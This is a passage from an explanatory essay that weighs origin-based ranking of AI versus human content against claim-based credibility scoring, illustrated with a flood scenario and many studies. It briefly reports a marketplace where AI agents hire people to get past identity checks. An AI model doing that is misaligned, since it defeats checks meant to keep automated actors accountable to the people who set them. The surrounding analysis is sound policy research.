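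In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the search company NAVER, simulated how large numbers of AI pages affect search results. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with known answers, and gathered ten Google results for each. They then added up to 20 AI-written articles per question. A small model, instructed to act as a search optimisation specialist, wrote these by blending the original pages.

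When AI articles made up half of the pool, they took 68% of the top ten places under BM25, a standard keyword method, and 76% under a ranker based on a language model. When they made up two-thirds, they took about 80% under both. Answers that a model wrote from the search results stayed about as accurate as before, at 68% to 70%. The AI articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%). The model had written the articles to rank well, so AI origin alone doesn't explain their share of the top ten.

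The results lost variety. Articles blended from the same ten pages can't independently confirm one another, and an error in one of those pages could spread to many of the articles. A reader who saw the same evacuation route in eight results might trust it more than they should.

In a second test, Yu and colleagues had a model write clickbait and replace facts in it with plausible errors. When these articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under BM25 but less than 0.1% under the language-model ranker. Neither ranker used information about origin. The model wrote the articles without the original pages, so they may have been less relevant, and the result doesn't show that the language-model ranker recognised falsehoods.

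A platform can also limit volume directly by capping how many posts it recommends from each account or by showing only one of several near-copies. These limits would restrict a person who reposts the same clips all day without affecting an official who publishes one AI-drafted safety guide (post C). They fail if one operator can open thousands of accounts, so some researchers want proof that each account belongs to a different person.

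### People who front for machines

An origin rule also changes how people behave. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, a problem also called proxy failure. Human origin may correlate with accuracy as long as nobody gains much by claiming it. Once a platform rewards human origin, makers of AI content have a reason to find people who will pass the content off as their own.

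Suppose that in the 1,000-post example, the makers of the 200 unbacked AI posts hire such people, while the makers of the backed AI posts stay honest. The platform now sees 800 "human-made" posts, of which 580 (72.5%) are accurate. If it fills 600 places from these, it gets 435 accurate posts on average, fewer than the 456 it would get by choosing at random from all 1,000. The rule also excludes all 200 posts that still carry an AI label, although 90% of them are accurate.

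Markets for similar services already exist. By 2010, according to Porcelli, people were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, for as little as a dollar per thousand. The online network Idena later gave accounts to people who passed a test that everyone took at the same time. Organisers then paid some of these people for access to their accounts, and by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts.

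Recording how someone writes makes fronting more work but doesn't prevent it. *Humanly* (2026) presents a tool that records typing, clipboard use and AI assistance, and issues a certificate. The paper acknowledges that a writer can still copy out AI text by hand or dictate it.

People can also fake support for a post by citing a page that doesn't back it up. A checker can catch this by opening the page, but reading a post closely may reveal little about who wrote it.

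### Testimony and reviews

Some posts are testimony, such as the eyewitness photograph of the flood (post A). They are useful because they show what someone witnessed. If nobody was there, the testimony is false, so requiring a human witness is a way of requiring accuracy.

An account is testimony if it comes from someone who was there, whoever or whatever wrote the sentences. A resident could describe the water to a model in Tagalog and post the model's English translation, and it would still be her testimony. Someone who spent the day in another city could write a vivid description by hand, but it would be made up. A rule based on who wrote the text would get both cases wrong. The recycled flood photograph (post B) also came from a human witness, but it showed a different flood.

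A product review similarly implies that the reviewer used the product. A model that has processed a thousand reviews of a hotel might describe it accurately, but readers would take the description for one more guest's experience. Readers also rely on average ratings, so a hundred such reviews could outweigh those from actual guests. Someone the hotel pays to praise it without visiting does the same damage. Checking for a booking record would help against both and, unlike Yelp's ban on AI drafts, would let a guest who struggles with written English use a model to phrase a complaint.

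### Art and creators' income

In art, people may value human origin for its own sake. Someone who buys a drawing of the flooded street might feel cheated to learn that a model made it, even if they still like how it looks. This preference doesn't depend on evidence about accuracy. It justifies honest labels and filters, such as Pixiv's switch for hiding AI work. It is a weaker reason to rank AI art lower for everyone, because other viewers don't share the preference, though a site devoted to human art can reasonably do so by default.

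Protecting creators' income is a different reason to rank human work higher. When a video generated in a minute takes a place in the feed, a film-maker can't have that place, and if enough film-makers give up, viewers lose work they would have wanted. A platform could favour human work for this reason without claiming that it is better, just as a town might reserve market stalls for local growers.

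Such a rule would help only creators who qualify under it. An illustrator who draws by hand and colours with AI might lose money, while people who pass off AI work as their own would collect some of the benefit. Medium excludes fully AI-generated articles from its payment programme, and a rule like that directs money to writers more precisely than ranking does.

A higher rank may also do little for creators whose audience no longer clicks. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites publishers who reported that visits from search had fallen by 70% to 80%. It connects such losses with AI systems that answer questions without sending anyone to the original page. It also reports that the share of people who click on the top result fell from 27% to 11% in AI-augmented search. A newspaper that an origin rule moved from third place to first would still lose most of the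 readers who used to click on the top result.

### Who counts in a public consultation

In a public consultation, a comment's legitimacy depends partly on its human origin, because officials want to know what the people affected think. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that realistic bots will make it easier for small groups to create "a majority illusion". If one opponent of a new flood wall sent the council a thousand AI-written comments under different names, the comments would mislead the council about opinion in the town even if every argument in them were sound.

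People did this on a far larger scale before chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots generated nearly 18 million of the comments, using methods far more rudimentary than today's AI.

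People ran those bots. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that a campaign funded by broadband companies to support the repeal had produced 8.5 million fake comments in the names of real people. A college student who opposed it had submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

A rule against AI-written text would not have solved this problem. People could write the template letters, and the rule would give those letters the same standing as a citizen's own comment. It would also exclude a resident who knew what she wanted to say but used a model to phrase it. The people running a consultation need to know that each comment comes from one real member of the public who agreed to send it.

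### What a personhood credential would prove

Adler and colleagues propose a way to establish part of this. A personhood credential would be a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing who. It would work in two stages:

1. **Enrolment.** An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. The check depends on something an AI can't do online, such as having appeared in person to get a passport.
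2. **Use.** The holder proves to a website that they have a valid credential, without showing the credential itself. They have a different pseudonym at each site, so the sites and the issuer can't link their activity even by working together.

The council could then accept one comment per credential, so the student would have needed 7.7 million of them. Porcelli cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting past identity checks, at a median of $25. At that price, renting the credentials would have cost more than $190 million. Real prices might be much lower, and some people would lend a credential for free to a cause they support, but each extra comment would again take some money or effort.

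The credential would prove that a person stands behind an account, but not that the person wrote what it posts, because, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a holder can hand the account to an AI. Porcelli proposes using the European Union's digital identity wallets to let people into a section of the web closed to undeclared bots, and he also accepts that a page there "may be written by a machine". A credential also would not show that a commenter lives in the town, or that a post is true, since the person who recycled the old photograph in post B could get one too.

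One person might also hold several credentials. Adler and colleagues favour multiple issuers, so that no single body decides who counts as a person online. In Porcelli's design, each issuer gives a person a fixed allowance of single-use tokens for a set period. The number of visitors that one person can pretend to be on a site in that period is at most the sum of the allowances from the issuers it accepts:

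N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …

If a site accepted three issuers that each allowed five tokens, one person could appear as 15 visitors. Even this limit would not yet hold, because the current wallet design lets people delete a pseudonym and create another with a fresh allowance. The scheme would also exclude anyone without an EU identity document in a wallet.

Credentials let a ranking system limit volume per person without judging who wrote what. Adler and colleagues also mention that platforms could boost verified accounts. Such a boost would amount to an origin rule for accounts, and would reduce the reach of people without credentials even when their posts are accurate and their own work.

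### Human text for future models

Developers train language models partly on text from the web. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when developers repeatedly train them on other models' output, an effect known as model collapse. Bandara and colleagues worry about a similar loop in published knowledge, in which AI agents write pages from pages that other agents wrote, with nobody returning to an original source. They propose that every page declare one of four levels:

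| Level | How the page came about |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI wrote it and no person reviewed it |
| 1 | AI wrote it and a person edited it |
| 2 | A person wrote it with help from AI |
| 3 | A person wrote it without AI |

Search engines would rank level 0 below the other levels for informational queries, and AI agents would give level 3 the most weight on factual claims. Publishers would have to sign the level they declare, so others could trace a false declaration and stop trusting that publisher's signature. Pages would also list their sources, so an agent could notice a long chain of AI pages with no human-authored source.

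Developers need human training data, which is a good reason to record origin and preserve human archives. They can use those records to choose what goes into a training set without changing what readers see. Ranking affects the supply of human writing only indirectly, if people write less because fewer readers find their work.

The levels can be a poor guide to accuracy. The official's checked safety guide would be at level 1, while a neighbour's guide, written from memory with an outdated evacuation route, would be at level 3. An automatic river gauge has no human author, but its readings come from outside the loop and may be the best evidence the town has. Listing sources would address the loop better than levels would, if measurements also counted as original sources.

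### Search software that favours AI text

It is tempting to assume that a ranking system that ignores origin treats human and AI work alike. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, found that this may be wrong. They had the model Llama 2 rewrite scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning. In a sample, human judges almost always found the two versions equally relevant to a query. The researchers then mixed the versions together and ran searches on them. Keyword methods ranked the human versions higher. Neural search models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, mostly favoured the AI versions. The measure was:

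Δ = (score for human texts − score for AI texts) ÷ average of the two scores

The score for human or AI texts is higher when relevant texts of that kind appear nearer the top of the results. On the first result alone, the neural model ANCE scored 15.3 for human abstracts and 24.7 for AI ones. Δ, the human score minus the AI score as a percentage of their average, was therefore −47%.

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural models process AI text more easily because its wording is more predictable. Later tests suggest that the preference for AI text comes from how developers train the models. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found no consistent preference in models that had not yet been trained on examples of relevant passages. One of these, Contriever, had a Δ of about +20% on the abstracts, which fell to about −26% after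 training on MS MARCO. Most models trained on AI-written passages came to prefer AI text, which could create another loop if developers take training data from a web full of it. The passage that was more predictable to a model ranked higher only about half the time, as expected by chance.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant favoured AI text on every dataset, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Results for the other eight were mixed. Both AI text and passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words, so a model can learn to reward this style along with relevance.

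AI assistants that choose between products may have a similar bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same product. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Beyond this general preference for AI text, Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If all models share the taste, a shopping site could not cancel it out by using several. The models tested are about two or more years old, and current ones may choose differently.

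None of these studies tested a commercial search engine, so the size of the bias in everyday search is unknown. If it is substantial, a journalist's article could rank below an AI paraphrase that adds nothing to it. That would be a good reason for a platform to correct its software, but a general penalty on AI content would be too crude, because the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model and the material. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing the style of the training examples, and separately by removing the style-related part of each text's numerical representation. A platform could check for the bias by running searches on matched human and AI passages, as Dai and colleagues did. It would need to know the origin of the test passages, but not of every post in the feed.

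## What should ranking measure instead?

A ranking system can measure how a publisher behaves, whether a post's claims are accurate, whether people who usually disagree with each other find the post helpful, how reliable its source has been, or whether users are later glad they saw it. People can game all of these measures, and none is enough on its own. For posts that make factual claims, the best approach is to judge the claims and use provenance as evidence where it is relevant.

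### Conduct

Google Search judges pages by their usefulness and penalises publishers for certain kinds of behaviour. Google (2023) explained this policy by recalling an earlier rise in mass-produced content written by people. Banning all human writing would have seemed unreasonable, so Google improved its systems for rewarding quality "however it is produced".

The main penalty is for "scaled content abuse", producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little value to users. In March 2024, this rule replaced one against automatically generated content, according to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026). The old rule had become hard to apply because language models made fluent text almost free to produce and light editing could hide its origin.

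Google publishes no formula or page count that triggers the penalty. A machine-learning system called SpamBrain demotes offending pages without notice, and human reviewers can also penalise a site, which may then appeal. Google also pays raters to help evaluate its systems. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* quotes their instructions, which are to give such sites the lowest rating even if the raters aren't sure how the pages were made.

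Google does not seem to exclude text just because it is AI-generated. In *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, Law (2026) ran an AI-text detector on about 150,000 pages from Google's top ten results in June 2026. Pages with at least 80% AI-generated text made up 8.4% of those in first position and 11.7% of those in tenth. In a separate sample, Google had indexed 49% of the pages with little AI text and 40% of those with the most. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools and made the detector.

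Law suspects that AI pages do slightly worse because they are usually of lower quality, but the study didn't measure quality. Links could also explain the difference. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, AI had written or edited text on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. A search engine that favours well-linked sites would therefore show less AI text even if it ignored both origin and quality.

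It is less clear that penalising conduct improves search results. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones", on three search engines for about a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more repetitive and to have more affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission. Google's updates helped, but only temporarily. The study ended in September 2023, before the current policy. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a later period. It found that three general updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites in the results, though the average may hide changes in particular kinds of search.

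People who judge conduct also disagree about where to draw the boundaries. When two members of Bevendorff's team independently sorted the leading websites into categories such as magazines, content farms and spam, they agreed on only 76% of them.

Publishers can evade the rule by spreading their output across many sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 sites, all dominated by AI text, that shared one advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. The shared account is evidence of mass production that doesn't depend on detecting AI, though an owner could hide the connection by opening more accounts.

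A conduct rule would do little about the false flood posts, because the recycled photograph (post B) and the invented dam collapse (post D) could each be the only thing their posters shared all year.

### The same rules for people and machines

*Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) makes a general argument for ignoring origin when enforcing rules. Its example is a post claiming that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day, which someone might have made up or copied from a chatbot. Readers who don't know which are equally likely to believe it and come to harm either way, so the platform has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

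Special rules for AI content also tend to leave gaps. Meta's original policy on manipulated media covered only videos in which people appeared to say words they hadn't said, so it missed fake audio recordings. Fisher and colleagues recommend that platforms apply their ordinary rules on misinformation, harassment and hate speech to all content.

Their argument is about which posts a platform should remove or restrict. They only conjecture, in a footnote, that ignoring origin also has merits when a platform decides what to amplify. Ranking differs because the platform has to guess about posts nobody has checked. Knowing a post's origin could improve those guesses, as it would have for American newspaper articles in 2025. The argument for neutrality is therefore strongest once the platform knows what a post claims and what harm it could do.

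Fisher and colleagues accept some uses of origin. They support labels because readers have an interest in knowing who or what is behind a claim. They also think a platform may reasonably demote bot accounts so that people mostly encounter other people. Bots have no free-speech rights to weigh against that interest, although readers may still want to see what some of them post.

### Scoring the claims

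To catch a single false post from an otherwise quiet account, a platform has to assess what the post claims. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) proposes a method that gives each post a credibility score and then reorders an existing feed.

The score uses Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. Each note includes its writer's verdict on whether the post is misleading. A "helpful" rating counts as a vote for that verdict, and a "not helpful" rating counts as a vote against it. A language model, helped where possible by a search of news articles, adds ten votes of its own. Then:

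credibility = votes that the post is not misleading ÷ all votes

Suppose a note calls post B misleading, and 30 people rate the note helpful while 10 do not. This gives the post 10 favourable votes out of 40. The model's classification counts as another 10 votes. If the model classifies the post as misleading, the post's credibility is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. If it does not, the post's credibility is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. A post without notes scores either 0 or 1, because all its votes come from the model.

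The method then looks for the order that minimises:

α × total places moved − Σ (chance of being seen × credibility)

The first term is the total number of places that posts move from their original positions. The constant α sets how strongly the method preserves the original order, which reflects what the platform expects people to engage with. The chance that a viewer sees a post falls with each position. If it is 0.8 for the first position and 0.64 for the second, swapping a first post with a credibility of 0.2 and a second post with a credibility of 0.9 improves the credibility term by (0.8 − 0.64) × (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.112. The swap moves two posts one place each, so it is worthwhile if α is below half that, 0.056. The same swap at positions ten and eleven would require α to be below about 0.008, since fewer people scroll that far.

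Bayiz and colleagues tested the method on simulated feeds of 50 posts from 2021 to 2024, originally ranked by likes. Moving credible posts up meant moving some popular ones down. A method using every post's original score could achieve the best possible trade-off between credibility and popularity. Their method, using only the original order, came within 7% of that ideal on both measures, and within 4% for viewers who look at about five posts. A browser extension could therefore reorder a feed almost as efficiently as the platform, if it had the credibility scores.

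No real viewers took part, and likes are a crude measure of engagement. The evaluation also used the same credibility score that the method was designed to raise, so the results don't show that viewers would believe fewer falsehoods.

The scores also depend on the accuracy of the model's votes. On 1,165 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, the best set-up achieved an F1 score of 79%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Searching the news improved the labels when articles from the time were available, but seemed to make them worse when they weren't. The test used GPT-4o, so a current model would probably do better, though it would still have little to search in the first hour of a flood.

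Because every rating counts equally, a large group could also discredit an accurate note by rating it unhelpful. A thousand coordinated ratings would far outweigh the model's ten votes.

### Agreement across divides

X chooses which notes to display with a formula that makes this harder. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the feature's original title, describe how it predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

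predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here, μ is raters' general tendency to find notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient a particular rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software estimates from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain, and it is the note's score.

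As a simplified example, suppose 950 equally lenient raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 50 have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Helpful, 950 raters at +1 | Helpful, 50 raters at −1 | Helpful overall | f_n | μ + i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 90% | 10% | 86% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Note Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |

An earlier version of the system required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", so it would have accepted P and rejected Q. The formula ranks Q above P because P's popularity comes from one side. Adding a thousand more raters at +1 who like P would barely change the ranking.

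Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the formula in surveys of the platform's users. The notes it selected appealed to people with different political views and made readers less likely to agree with misleading claims. When Twitter introduced the system, people who saw notes on posts were also less likely to reshare those posts than people who didn't. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly requires agreement between people who have disagreed about notes in the past.

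Bridging-based ranking extends the idea to other content, so that an item rises when people who usually disagree with each other respond well to it. Polis, an online tool for public participation, raises statements that several opinion groups support. Twitter's results are for notes beneath posts, so they don't show how a whole feed ranked this way would work. People rating a note have to consider whether it is helpful, but they can like a post without thinking. A bridging feed might therefore favour pleasant, harmless posts over an accurate report of one party's wrongdoing.

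Agreement is also different from truth. A correct note will not appear if one side refuses to accept it, and both sides may share a false belief. Residents of every political persuasion could share post B in good faith, since an old flood photograph doesn't divide them. A group could also try to fool the formula by having some members rate like their opponents for a few months before the whole group approves the same note.

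### The record of the source

A platform often knows something about who posted an item before anyone has checked it. A simple reliability score is:

reliability = (accurate posts + 1) ÷ (checked posts + 2)

An account with no history scores 0.5. One with two accurate posts out of two scores 0.75, and one with 48 out of 50 scores 0.94, so a short run of luck earns less trust than a long, mostly accurate record.

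If the platform counts every published correction as an error, a newspaper that admits its mistakes will score worse than one that hides them. It would be better to count the errors that other people found, and to count them more heavily if the newspaper left them uncorrected.

Who does the checking also matters. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. They also cite research in which ordinary people from both sides of American politics largely agreed about which news sources were good, even when they knew their ratings might influence feeds. A politically balanced panel might therefore produce source ratings that more people accept. It would work best for well-known publications, since few panel members would have heard of a small town's local news page.

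A claim can be unsupported even when it cites a good source. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the AI-written summaries in Google's results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Source quality had little to do with whether the summaries represented the sources faithfully. A resident who trusts a summary because it cites the water authority could still be misled.

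People can also buy a good reputation. He and Govindan found that a web address that belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Google prohibits exploiting expired addresses this way, as well as placing material on a respected site mainly to borrow its ranking. A platform should therefore attach a record to the organisation responsible for the content and reset that record when the owner changes.

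Source scores are least useful for newcomers. The resident who took the eyewitness photograph (post A) may never have posted about news before, so her account would score 0.5, the same as a new account that someone opened to spread post D.

### Quality and what users value later

Useful content has to be more than accurate. The editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues looked for different things in news than in answers to questions, so a single quality score would suit one task better than the other. Automated tools couldn't reliably replace the editors, so a platform that wants to measure quality probably has to keep asking people.

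The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill*, a draft that American states could adopt, would make large platforms do something similar. By default, feeds that use personal data would have to maximize "long-term user value", which means how well outcomes match the preferences users express on reflection. Clicks and viewing time would not count as evidence of those preferences. A platform could instead ask a sample of users whether each post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and rank posts by the predictions.

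Platforms would also have to test changes to their ranking systems for at least 12 months by keeping some users on the old version. They would publish the results for both groups every year and pay for an independent audit. A long test could show, for example, that a change raised satisfaction in its first month but lowered it by the end of the year.

The bill leaves the choice of metrics largely to the platforms, which could pick ones that make them look good. It also doesn't require accuracy. Someone who fled their home because of the dam video might rate the warning as extremely valuable if surveyed before learning it was fake.

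User value is a better guide to entertainment, where people can usually judge whether they enjoyed something. The bill would require simple controls that let users choose which types of item to see or block, which could include AI-generated videos.

Filters are not enough when other people's safety depends on what someone believes. Google already gives more weight to signs of reliability on health, civic and financial topics. A platform should choose which standard to apply based on what a post presents as true, since its topic or format alone can mislead. An AI cartoon of a talking fish in a flooded high street is entertainment, but post D needs checking even if its maker labels it comedy.

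### Where provenance belongs

Provenance can help a platform judge claims. If the town council signs a notice, the platform can use the council's track record to judge it. A signed capture date could expose post B, and if the file has no credential, a search for older copies could do the same. Provenance is also direct evidence about claims of how something came to exist, such as "I took this today" and "I drew this by hand".

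Post D makes a claim of this kind because it is presented as a recording. A watermark from a video generator would refute that claim. The same watermark on the water authority's animated simulation of a breach wouldn't refute anything, since the simulation isn't presented as a recording.

Used in this way, provenance changes the platform's estimate of whether a post is true, and human work earns no bonus for being human.

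### Is origin cheaper and more neutral?

Supporters of origin rules may reply that judging accuracy is slow, expensive and political, while whether AI produced the content is a plain, neutral fact.

He and Govindan's cost estimates lend some support to the first part of this argument. They estimated that classifying 100,000 websites with Binoculars, a free detector, cost about $300. But in September 2026 their system failed to flag any of 67 new sites made with the website builder Wix, and it missed every test site written by several leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. With Pangram, a commercial detector, the system identified all the new Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000. That is still about a dollar per site, and checking every claim on a site would probably cost far more.

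A platform can, however, concentrate its checks on consequential posts that are about to reach many people. If a check costs $20 and the post is expected to get 200,000 views, the cost is a hundredth of a cent per view. For the millions of posts that hardly anyone sees, origin is still the cheaper signal, and mistakes in either direction matter less.

People dispute a text's origin as well as whether its claims are misleading. They disagree about how much editing makes a text AI-generated, and detectors give conflicting results on polished writing. He and Govindan's system classified a website that hosts the Bible as AI-dominated, because detectors tend to mistake text that language models have memorised for AI-generated text.

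An origin rule that penalises AI text would also fall more heavily on small businesses and local groups than on large institutions. Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text on the least-connected sites, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The best-connected sites include Harvard and the European Union. Source ratings could favour established institutions too, but a platform can justify an accuracy penalty by pointing to an error, whereas an origin rule would penalise a roofer's AI-written page even if it were correct.

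### Ranking the four flood posts

This example uses invented numbers to rank the flood posts in the first hour. The platform starts with a predicted engagement score for each post: 0.90 for the dam video (D), 0.80 for the old photograph (B), 0.70 for the eyewitness photograph (A) and 0.40 for the checked safety guide (C).

**The origin rule** halves the score of anything an AI made. D falls to 0.45 and C to 0.20, while A and B keep their scores.

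**The claim-based rule** multiplies each score by a credibility estimate that doesn't use provenance. C gets 0.9 because its advice matches the emergency services' instructions. D gets 0.1 because the water authority says the dam is intact. A and B both get 0.6, since each is a plausible but unconfirmed picture of a flood.

**The combined rule** adds provenance where a post makes a claim about origin:

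1. A and B both claim to show the high street today. An image search finds B in a three-year-old article, so its credibility falls to 0.05. A has no earlier copies and a signed capture time from this afternoon, so its credibility rises to 0.85.
2. D claims to be a recording, but has a watermark from a video generator. Its credibility falls to 0.02.
3. C makes no claim that a person wrote it. The official's signature confirms who checked it, which raises its credibility to 0.95.
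4. The platform multiplies these estimates by predicted engagement, as before.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Origin rule | Claim-based rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, eyewitness photograph | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| B, old photograph | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| C, checked guide | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| D, invented dam collapse | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| **Order** | D, B, A, C | B, A, D, C | B, A, C, D | A, C, B, D |

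The origin rule ranks the old photograph first and the safety guide last, below the fake video (D). It would do even worse if D's maker removed the watermark and the detector missed the video, because D would keep its score of 0.90 and stay at the top.

The claim-based rule puts the guide above the video, but it still ranks B first because there is not yet any evidence to distinguish the two photographs. Finding the older copy would correct the ranking, but that might take until the evening.

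The combined rule gives the best order here, but it depends on the evidence being available. If B's poster had posted a screenshot of an old, unpublished photograph, the search would find nothing and B would score 0.48. If the resident's phone also didn't sign her picture, A would score 0.42 and rank below B. The guide would also keep its high score after it went out of date, so the platform should let the scores of safety information expire.
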